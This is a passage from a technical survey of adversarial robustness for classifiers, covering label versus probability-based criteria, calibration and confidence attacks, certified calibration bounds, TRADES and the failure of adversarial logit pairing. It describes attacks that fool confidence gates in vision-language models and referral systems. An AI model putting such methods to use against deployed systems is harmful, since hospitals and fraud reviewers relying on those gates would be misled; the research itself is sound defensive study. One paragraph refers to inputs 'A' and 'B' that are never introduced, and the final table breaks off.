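Pang and colleagues agree that a shortage of data can cause a trade-off, and progress since 2022 fits that explanation well. Their best CIFAR-10 network scored 88.57% on unperturbed images and 63.74% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.68% and 73.71%, achieved with TRADES, a larger network and hundreds of millions of generated images. The 2026 leader does slightly better under attack, but on unperturbed images it is still 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinarily trained model in Bunzel's comparison.

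### Why AutoAttack can't settle it

Pang and colleagues still evaluate classifiers by the label criterion. If the true label is constant across the perturbation set, a label that is wrong under the usual error is also wrong under SCORE, so they saw no need for a new test.

That makes their results comparable with everyone else's, but it leaves their main claim untested. In the three-number example, the true model and the flat model both predict the first class everywhere. AutoAttack would therefore give them the same score, even though the true model matches the true probabilities exactly and the flat model's output does not depend on them.

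The assumption of a constant label also sometimes fails at the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of those, the network gave the same answer as most of the people. Robust accuracy counts these answers as errors, even though a classifier that follows the evidence should give them. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

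The panel had only three insiders, and attacking a different network would produce different images. Still, 727 images are about 7% of the test set, more than enough to affect the ranking of leading models.

### Tests against human judgments

A direct test of local equivariance needs the true class probabilities at both the original and the perturbed input. For photographs, the nearest substitute is the spread of human answers. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR10H, with more than 500,000 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 50 per image. Human disagreement is an imperfect substitute for the true probabilities, because people can also be careless or share a bias.

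Several studies use these judgments, but they leave out part of the test:

- *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) treats them as approximate true probabilities and finds that both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers tend to make their errors on images people disagree about.
- *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) measures a model's loss against human label distributions after a simple gradient attack. People judged the unperturbed images, so this resembles the usual robust error more than SCORE.
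- *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) scores outputs against the full distribution of human answers, using KL among other measures, but on unperturbed images.

To test local equivariance, researchers could collect perhaps 50 judgments of each perturbed image as well, and check whether the classifier's probabilities shift in the same way as the human answers. Bartoldson and colleagues collected judgments of attacked images, but only four per image, which is enough to estimate a label but not a distribution.

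Synthetic data avoid the problem because the true probabilities are known. Zhang and Sun used a synthetic data set called Moons, in which two crescent-shaped classes overlap. They measured only whether labels were correct and stable, so the one-dimensional tests by Pang and colleagues remain the more direct evidence.

### Limits set by overlapping classes

The classes in the Moons dataset overlap, so under the label criterion even a classifier that knows the true probabilities is wrong whenever the less likely class occurs. This unavoidable error, called the Bayes error, is 8.54%.

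Robust training requires each example's label to hold at nearby points too. Zhang and Sun model this as averaging each class's distribution over the perturbation set, the kind of smoothing Pang and colleagues object to. The averaging raises the Bayes error on Moons to 9.24%. When inputs too close to a class boundary to have a stable label are also counted, certified robust accuracy can be at most 85.72%. A network trained for certification reached 84.24%, while its accuracy on unperturbed inputs fell from 91.23% to 89.66%.

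Under a stricter test, which requires the classifier to give the correct label for every sampled neighbor of an input, certified robust accuracy on Moons fell from 84.24% to practically zero. Where classes overlap, a large enough sample will contain neighbors with the less likely label, and a classifier can't match those without getting others wrong. It can still satisfy local equivariance, because it can correctly report probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two classes.

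Zhang and Sun's ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 is probably too low. It applies to perturbations of 2/255, yet the leading model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. If the ceiling were correct, AutoAttack would have to miss harmful perturbations on at least 7.8% of the test images, even though it can use perturbations four times as large.

Bartoldson and colleagues put the limit much higher. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated that accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90%. Assuming their human panel would correctly classify every image the network got right, the panel's average accuracy would be 90.46%.

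### When the class changes and the output doesn't

The opposite failure is a classifier that keeps its answer when the correct class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet network that can run backwards from its last layer to an image. The last layer holds the 1,000 logits and many other numbers that the classifier ignores. They combined the logits of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The network's ordinary error rate was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks of the time. A gradient search also found such images for a standard network.

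Those changes were far larger than any usual perturbation set allows. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the same failure within the permitted limits. One of their examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most small perturbations then have no effect, so the classifier is very robust by the usual measures. But a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become the same image after this step and so get identical outputs.

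Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used this failure to attack a certified model. A proof showed that the model labelled 87% of MNIST test digits correctly and would keep those labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 digits, they found a similar training image of a different class, aligned the two, and moved the digit towards it within that limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The model kept its original label for 96% of the altered digits, but its labels matched the people's for only 63%. For 50 digits that one researcher altered by hand, they matched for 12%.

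The proof was correct, but it used the original label as the reference. The criteria differ in whether they catch this kind of error. Suppose a perturbation turns a 3 into a clear 5 and the classifier's output doesn't change:

| Criterion | Reference for the output after the perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label invariance | The classifier's original label | Passes |
| Output-distribution invariance | The classifier's original output | Passes |
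| Robust accuracy | The true label of the original image | Passes |
| Error-region comparison | The true label of the altered image | Fails |
| Local equivariance | The true probabilities of the altered image | Fails |

The error-region comparison is enough to catch an unchanged output when the true label changes. But if a perturbation only makes a clear 3 ambiguous, lowering the true probability that it is a 3 from 0.99 to 0.60, local equivariance is the only criterion in the table under which an unchanged output fails.

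A limit smaller than 0.4 makes true class changes rarer, but Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained against changes below 0.1 per pixel agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network did. Some of their comparisons rest on few images. At a limit of 0.3, only 21 of the 100 automated changes altered the human label. The undefended network matched the new label on 33% of those, and a network adversarially trained for that limit matched it on none.

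A better measure of distance between images wouldn't easily solve the problem either. An ideal measure would place every image of the same class closer to the original than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because one could use it to classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbor.

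## Whether changes in confidence matter when the label holds

Faint noise on a clear scan might lower a classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the predicted label or the true class probabilities. This is a failure under output-distribution invariance and local equivariance but not under label invariance, so anyone who judges by the label has to explain why the change is harmless. The best evidence on whether such changes matter comes from attacks that cause them deliberately.

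### Attacks that reorder predictions

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) found that high certainty stops being a reliable sign of a correct prediction under attacks that change labels. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) designed the first attack that changes no labels. It lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones, and it shrinks any perturbation that would change a label. Accuracy stays the same, but confidence becomes less useful for telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

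One way to measure damage to a classifier's confidence is to let it answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. The average selective risk over all thresholds summarizes how useful the confidence is, and lower is better. In one test, an attacker with no access to the target network's internals used other networks as stand-ins and changed each pixel value by at most 0.005 (about 1.3/255). For a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, the average selective risk rose from 0.070 to 0.437, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%.

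They also attacked SelectiveNet, a design that learns which inputs to answer. One version answered 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images with an error rate of 0.67%, which the attack raised to 8.29%. The rate could have reached at most 8.30%, which would have required the network to answer every image it mislabelled (6.46% of the total).

Galil and El-Yaniv report serious damage even from changes of 0.0005 in pixel values. This is less of a practical concern because ordinary image files store those values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the image would erase such a change.

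The attacker also needs to know which predictions are correct, although a second accurate model can supply a good guess. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attackers who don't need this knowledge because they shift uncertainty in the same direction for every input. For example, they could make a system treat every patient's data as insufficient for a diagnosis.

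### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

An attack can also make confidence too high or too low overall. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big\lvert \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \big\rvert,$$

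where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.90 and 70% of its predictions are correct, its gap is 0.20.

A classifier can have a perfect ECE and useless confidence. If it is right 88% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.88, its ECE is zero, but nobody can use its confidence to find the errors. The Brier score penalizes this. In its top-label version, $c_n$ is 1 if prediction $n$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $z_n$ is the confidence:

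$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (c_n - z_n)^2.$$

The classifier that always outputs a confidence of 0.88 has a Brier score of 0.106. Another with the same accuracy outputs 0.95 when it is right and 0.40 when it is wrong, and has a worse ECE (0.092) but a much better Brier score (0.021).

### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks that had to keep the perturbation small and the predicted label unchanged. The second requirement is label invariance, imposed on the attacker.

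The underconfidence attack narrows the gap in probability between the top two classes. The overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 1. A combined attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones. A random attack gives each image an arbitrary confidence. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

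| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Combined | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random | 0.514 | 0.558 |

The overconfidence attack looks mild because it can't raise an accurate classifier's ECE by much. If confidence were 1 on every image, the ECE would equal the error rate, which is 0.119 here. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the attack improved the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028. The network had been slightly underconfident, and the attack raised its mean confidence from 0.936 to 0.992. This probably made its errors harder to spot, but the ECE doesn't measure that.

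Raising confidence also takes more queries than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images with about 90% confidence, the attack needed 8.5 queries to the network on average to lower confidence by ten points, and 36.5 to raise it by ten. Softmax explains part of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires changing the logit gap by 0.8, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 requires changing the gap by 2.4.

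### Detectors and defenses

Obadinma and colleagues ran three standard attack detectors on the perturbed images. They scored each detector by how often it ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense scored 100% against an ordinary label-changing attack, but 70.5% against the underconfidence version and 52.3% against the overconfidence version. The drops were smaller on traffic signs, where no detector lost more than 9 points when the attacker could use the network's gradients.

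They tested defenses only against the combined attack. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling didn't help at all (the ECE under attack was 0.643). Adversarial training reduced the ECE under attack to 0.431, but accuracy fell to 79.0%. The two best defenses brought it down to about 0.22, and both have clear limits:

- Compression scaling, their own method, moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range, on the assumption that the classifier is usually right. It uses only the confidence, so if an attack has ranked a wrong answer above a right one, it has no way of knowing.
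- The other method misleads attackers who search by querying the classifier's scores. It may not stop an attacker who has the gradients.

They also attacked three CIFAR-100 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and judged them unsuitable because their ECE was between 0.137 and 0.190 before any attack. That is a fair reason not to use them in a hospital, but the attack raised the ECE of two of these networks by only 0.02 and 0.03, less than with any other defense they tested on CIFAR-100. Output-distribution invariance doesn't penalize a network whose confidence is stable but poorly calibrated from the start.

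*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) proposes a defense specifically against underconfidence, training the network on perturbed images that it labels correctly but with low confidence.

### A hospital that refers uncertain scans

Suppose the hospital that sends every scan with confidence below 0.80 to a radiologist has 1,000 scans, and the classifier labels 900 of them correctly. The hospital accepts the labels of 800 scans automatically, and 20 of those labels are wrong. It refers the other 200 scans, and 80 of their labels are wrong. Assume that the radiologist corrects every error she sees, and that no permitted perturbation can change the classifier's label for any scan.

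| Attack | Scans referred | Wrong labels accepted | Error rate among accepted scans | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 2.5% | 90% |
| Lower confidence on 300 correct scans | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 90% |
| Raise confidence on 60 wrong scans | 140 | 80 | 9.3% | 90% |
| Raise 60 wrong scans, lower 60 correct ones | 200 | 80 | 10.0% | 90% |

The first attack multiplies the radiologist's workload by two and a half. The second quadruples the number of errors that reach patients. The last does the same without changing the number of referrals, so the workload would look normal. Under this attack, the classifier is wrong as often on accepted scans as on scans in general, so the referral rule does no better than referring scans at random.

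Robust accuracy is 90% in every row. Testing output-distribution invariance with a small tolerance could have revealed the problem, as could testing label invariance with "refer" counted as a label.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, describe a similar problem in fraud detection. A fraudster who makes a few extra transactions with legitimate accounts might lower the fraud score from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", but the case needs a manual review. They attacked networks that classify the points of a graph, such as accounts linked by transactions, and changed only the links of the point under attack. The effect was smaller than with images. With temperature scaling, the ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.089 on one standard dataset and from 0.055 to 0.135 on another. Changing one link can be enough to flip a label, so it is harder to keep the label fixed.

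### Confidence gates in vision-language models

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran the referral attack on models that answer questions about images. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, saved the result as an ordinary image, and checked that the model's answer was identical to its original answer.

In one study, researchers built a gate that estimates confidence from the model's internal state and accepts only confident answers. On normal images, it accepted 10% of the wrong answers. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test where half of the answers were wrong, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and question set, adjusting for each model's normal error rate. When the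 attack targeted the gate directly, the system was less accurate in all 12 than it would have been with no gate.

This attacker knew which answers were right and had full access to the model. A second attacker, tested on two of the confidence measures, didn't know the right answers and treated confident answers as correct. Those measures still ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Compressing the image as a JPEG reduced the range over which the attack could move confidence by between a quarter and two thirds.

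They then required the model's whole output distribution to stay close to the original at every step of the answer. With a limit of 0.2 nats of KL divergence, an average of 62% of the effect on one confidence measure remained. This may also count against the output criterion, but only weakly, because the limit is loose. By Pinsker's inequality, 0.2 nats allows a total variation of up to 0.32. At 0.05 nats, which allows up to 0.16, 36% of the effect remained, and the measure's ranking of right and wrong answers moved back towards chance for three of the four models. For the fourth, Gemma, it still ranked wrong answers above right ones. The measure is computed from the network's internal state, so even a strict limit on the output may not fully prevent changes in it.

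Some systems instead ask a language model to state its confidence in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that large drops in stated confidence are more likely when an attack also changes the answer.

### Certified calibration

Kumar and colleagues' certificate limits how much confidence can change on one input. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, use such limits to bound calibration over a whole dataset. They first showed that, on ImageNet, an attack that changed no labels and altered inputs by at most 2/255 raised an ordinary ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. For an adversarially trained version, the strongest attack at that limit raised the error from 9.03% to 13.54%.

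The method starts from inputs whose labels are certified, so an attacker can't change which predictions are correct. For each prediction it also needs a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on the confidence under attack. The Brier score is then easy to bound. Each prediction contributes its own squared gap, so the worst case puts every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

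$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{correct}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right).$$

Suppose a classifier makes one correct prediction with confidence 0.90 and one wrong prediction with confidence 0.60. Under attack, the first confidence stays between 0.70 and 0.97, and the second between 0.40 and 0.80. The average Brier score of the two predictions is 0.185 before the attack and at most 0.365 under it.

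The worst case for ECE is harder to find, because gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel within a bin. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide, and an attacker can set the confidence of a correct prediction anywhere from 0.60 to 0.70 and that of a wrong one anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60. The Brier score is worst when both are at 0.60, but they then share a bin with an accuracy of 0.50 and an average confidence of 0.60, so the ECE is only 0.10. Raising the correct prediction's confidence to 0.70 improves the Brier score but moves that prediction to the next bin. The gaps are then 0.30 and 0.60, and the ECE rises to 0.45.

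To find the worst ECE, one therefore has to choose a bin for every prediction as well as a confidence. Emde and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{a,\,z}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big\lvert \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{n,m}\,(c_n - z_{n,m}) \Big\rvert,$$

where $a_{n,m}$ is 1 if prediction $n$ goes in bin $m$ and 0 otherwise. Each prediction gets exactly one bin, and its confidence must respect both the bin's edges and the certified limits. This is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some variables are whole numbers and others can vary continuously. They solve it with ADMM, a method that improves one group of variables at a time.

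ADMM may stop before it reaches the true maximum, so its result can underestimate the worst case. The Brier bound does not have this problem, but the confidence limits hold only with high probability because they come from sampling.

The guarantees are useful only for small perturbations. The table gives the best results on CIFAR-10 for models with nearly the highest certified accuracy at each radius, after standard adversarial training.

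| Radius (Euclidean length) | Certified accuracy | Estimated worst ECE | Worst Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.087 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.289 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.363 |

A radius of 0.05 is so small that, spread evenly over all the values in a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by less than a quarter of 1/255. At a radius of 1, an attacker might raise the expected calibration error to 0.56 without changing any certified label. Fine-tuning the networks on attacks against calibration lowered this to 0.47, which is still too high for the confidence scores to be of much use.

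Fillioux and colleagues apply a faster method to medical images and bound the miscalibration of each confidence bin separately. Their bounds are better described as useful estimates than as certificates. At a radius of 0.1, the bounds held in 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled the calibration images, and in fewer when they didn't. The bounds were also often 0.3 to 0.5 away from the measured miscalibration. In addition, the method treats a change in accuracy under attack as sampling error, which is wrong if the attack flips labels.

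### Systems that use only the label

Changes in confidence do not matter if a system uses only the label. Without the radiologist, the hospital in the example would accept 100 wrong labels in every row of the table, so the attacks on confidence would make no difference.

A system that shows only a label may use confidence internally. A spam filter might block a message only if the probability of spam is above 0.95, to avoid losing real mail. An edit that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 lets the spam through, although "spam" is still the most likely class.

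Some real systems depend on scores. Obadinma and colleagues cite models that screen calls to child-maltreatment hotlines, and user studies in which people relied more on a model when its confidence was high. Galil and El-Yaniv say that the lender Lendbuzz approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay, but they give no details of how its system works. Well-documented systems that use only the predicted label are harder to find, partly because outsiders seldom know whether a label comes from applying a threshold to a score.

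A defender of the label criterion could also ask why an attacker who can perturb inputs wouldn't simply change the predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv answer that a fall in accuracy would raise suspicion. But a company needs true labels to notice that fall, and with those it can also calculate the ECE. It can notice a drop in mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 without any true labels. Emde and colleagues suggest that some attackers may want the company to notice, so that it takes the model out of service.

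Labels may already be well protected, but an attacker who can't flip a certified label may still be able to change its confidence. Improving label robustness doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, under AutoAttack, TRADES had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training (52.9% against 51.6%) but worse average selective risk (17.1% against 15.4%). A hospital that chose between these two methods by robust accuracy would pick the one whose confidence is less useful for deciding which scans to refer.

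## Whether training for one kind of stability produces the other

TRADES trains a network by penalizing changes in its output. Its networks were more accurate under attack than those from ordinary adversarial training, but their confidence was less useful. Several other methods also penalize output changes, and researchers then judge the trained networks mostly by their labels, which makes sense only if stable outputs lead to stable labels.

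All of these methods minimize a loss of the form

$$\text{error on } x \;+\; w \cdot D\big(\text{output at } x,\ \text{output at } x'\big),$$

where $x'$ is a perturbed copy of the training input $x$ and $w$ is a weight. They differ in how they choose $x'$ and in how they measure the distance $D$.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, started from ordinary distortions instead of attacks. In one of their examples, a classifier gives "fox" a score of 27% in one video frame and 63% in the next, although the frames look identical. Stability training adds random Gaussian noise to each image to get $x'$, and minimizes

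$$-\ln p_y(x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_i p_i(x) \ln p_i(x').$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for the true class $y$. Zheng and colleagues call the second term a KL divergence, but as written it is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. This equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p(x)$, which measures how spread out the original output is, so minimizing the second term also favors confident outputs.

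They tested the method on ImageNet photographs compressed as JPEGs. Under heavy compression, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.9%, and on the original photographs it barely changed (77.8% before, 77.9% after). So a penalty on output changes under one distortion improved accuracy under another. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) also found that stability training helped with a broader range of unseen distortions than adding distorted images to the training set.

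Penalizing changes in a network's outputs under random noise does almost nothing to protect it against deliberate attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 94.64% of unperturbed images correctly, but only 0.15% under a PGD attack. This result is weak evidence about whether stable outputs lead to stable labels, because random noise seldom produces the harmful perturbations and the penalty may never have applied to them.

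Virtual adversarial training replaces the random noise with the perturbation that changes the output most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, minimize

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \alpha \max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big),$$

and hold $p(x)$ fixed at its current value in the penalty. The penalty doesn't involve $y$, so it also works on unlabelled images. That was the main purpose: they wanted better accuracy from few labels, not protection from attackers.

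The gradient of the KL divergence is zero at $r = 0$, so it gives no direction for finding the worst $r$. The method therefore takes a tiny random step, computes the gradient there, and scales it to length $\epsilon$. Repeating the step brings the direction closer to the most sensitive one, but one repetition was enough in the experiments. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the error rate on ordinary test images was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for random directions.

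The labels also became more stable. On perturbed images that people could still recognize, the network trained this way made far fewer mistakes than one trained without the penalty. When the perturbation was large enough to ruin the image, the network also changed its answer more often. But the test used the same kind of perturbations as the training, and a stronger attack might have found more mistakes.

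### How TRADES splits robust error

TRADES starts from the label criterion and arrives at an output penalty. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some permitted perturbation gives a wrong label. Since "no perturbation" is always permitted, every input that the classifier already gets wrong counts. The rest are inputs that it gets right but that a perturbation can push across a class boundary. No input is in both groups, so

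$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}},$$

where $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the boundary error. We can apply this split to the CIFAR-10 accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list for a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.031 per pixel value, just under 8/255.

| Training | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training | 5.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
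| Adversarial training | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

At the higher weight, TRADES makes 2.4 points more ordinary errors than adversarial training but 12 points fewer boundary errors.

To reduce boundary error by training, one needs a version with a gradient. Take two classes and a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the label. A flip means that $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, so their product is zero or negative. Now let

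$$\phi(u) = \log_2(1 + e^{-u}).$$

This function is smooth, at least 1 when $u \le 0$, and positive everywhere else. It is therefore never smaller than a count that scores 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. Replacing both kinds of error in this way, with the true label $y$ written as $+1$ or $-1$, gives

$$R_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(f(x)\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \phi\big(f(x) f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

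for any $\lambda > 0$. Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper version, which compares the classifier with the best achievable one. If $f(x) = 2$, $f(x') = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the label has flipped and the second term is 1.89. If $f(x') = 0.5$, the label holds and the term falls to 0.45.

The second term limits how often the classifier's own prediction changes, which is label invariance. It doesn't use the true label, so the first term covers accuracy.

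### Where the KL penalty departs from the theory

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace $\phi$ with a general loss between the two outputs, and they call the resulting algorithm heuristic. Later papers, such as *SORA* (2026), write the penalty with KL divergence:

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big), \qquad \beta = 6 \text{ on CIFAR-10.}$$

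This change matters when the classes are nearly tied. If $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are both 0.1, $\phi$ is still 0.99, which penalizes the small margin because a slightly larger perturbation could flip the label. The KL divergence penalizes only a change in the output, so it is zero when the two outputs are identical, however close the classes are.

The output moved by 0.19 nats for input A and by about 0.001 nats for input B, so a KL penalty is more than 150 times larger for A, even though only B's label flipped. Cross-entropy between an input's original and new outputs would keep the guarantee, because with two classes it is at least 1 bit whenever the label flips. This is because it includes the entropy of the original output, which is high near a tie.

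The KL penalty can still protect labels because the accuracy term widens the gap between the top two class probabilities. If training lifts the top probability to 0.90, the gap is at least 0.80, and by Pinsker's inequality a KL divergence below 0.32 nats cannot flip the label. When the top two classes are nearly tied, even a tiny divergence can flip it. A distribution penalty is therefore a reasonable proxy for label stability on inputs that the network can learn to classify confidently, but a poor one on ambiguous inputs.

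Too much weight on the penalty causes a different problem, as it can move TRADES towards a constant classifier. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier has no ordinary error but a robust error of 100%, since a perturbation can always reach the next stripe. A constant classifier has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50% each, and TRADES moves towards it as the weight grows. The true label changes within the perturbation set in this example, so the perfect classifier's changes of label are correct, and it would do better than the constant classifier under local equivariance.

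On real images the effect is milder. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6%.

The best early evidence that penalizing changes in a model's output distribution can make its labels stable came from the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Models returned only labels, and the organizers scored each by the smallest perturbation that made it wrong. The TRADES entry, which was trained with such a penalty, won with an average perturbation size 11.41% above the runner-up's.

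### The failure of adversarial logit pairing

The same idea had gone badly wrong earlier that year. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied the penalty to the logits instead of the probabilities:

$$J \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x')\big).$$

Here $J$ is an adversarial training loss on a mix of original and attacked images, $D$ is based on Euclidean distance, and $x'$ comes from an attack that tries to change the predicted label. TRADES instead searches for the $x'$ that changes the output most.

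On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack with the penalty, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training without it and 1.5% for the best earlier defense. The attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to produce one particular wrong class, and ran for at most 10 steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran targeted attacks for up to 1,000 steps on the released model. Its accuracy was 0.6%, and it predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they hadn't released. Their published accuracy and the 0.6% may therefore describe different networks.

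Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images. Near some images, the logit-paired network had a lower and bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network. Such a surface can mislead an evaluator because PGD uses only the slope at its current position. Suppose a perturbation of 10 units in some direction flips the label, but the loss has a small bump at 2 units and dips before it rises again. An attack that starts at zero and moves 1 unit at a time climbs the bump and stays there. The evaluator then records the image as robust, although a perturbation within the limit flips its label.

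Training can create such bumps. The penalty depends only on the $x'$ that the training attack reaches, so a network can lower it either by keeping its output stable everywhere in the perturbation set or by making the attack stall. An evaluator who uses a similar attack can't tell which of these happened.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this with many more starting points in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They included two less compute-intensive methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper. Clean logit pairing penalizes logit differences between randomly chosen training images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. The table gives MNIST accuracy when an attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.3.

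| Training | One start, 40 steps | 10,000 starts, 200 larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, original images in $J$ | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training on half the images | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing both encourage small logits. Small logits, like a high temperature, make the output distribution look steady without moving the boundaries between classes, so it isn't surprising that these methods did little to keep labels from changing.

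Adversarial logit pairing did much better here. The version in the third row matched adversarial training without ever training on the labels of attacked images. This suggests that penalizing outputs alone can stabilize labels, at least on simple digits. Mosbach and colleagues are more cautious, because a distorted loss surface might still be hiding some failures. When every training image was attacked, adding the penalty lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.0% to 85.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a stronger attack cut accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6% for a model that Kannan and colleagues had released.

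### TRADES can mislead evaluators too

TRADES initially seemed to avoid this problem. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%.

However, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings but different random starting weights, and found that some runs failed in much the same way as logit pairing (*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*).

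| Run | Unperturbed images | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
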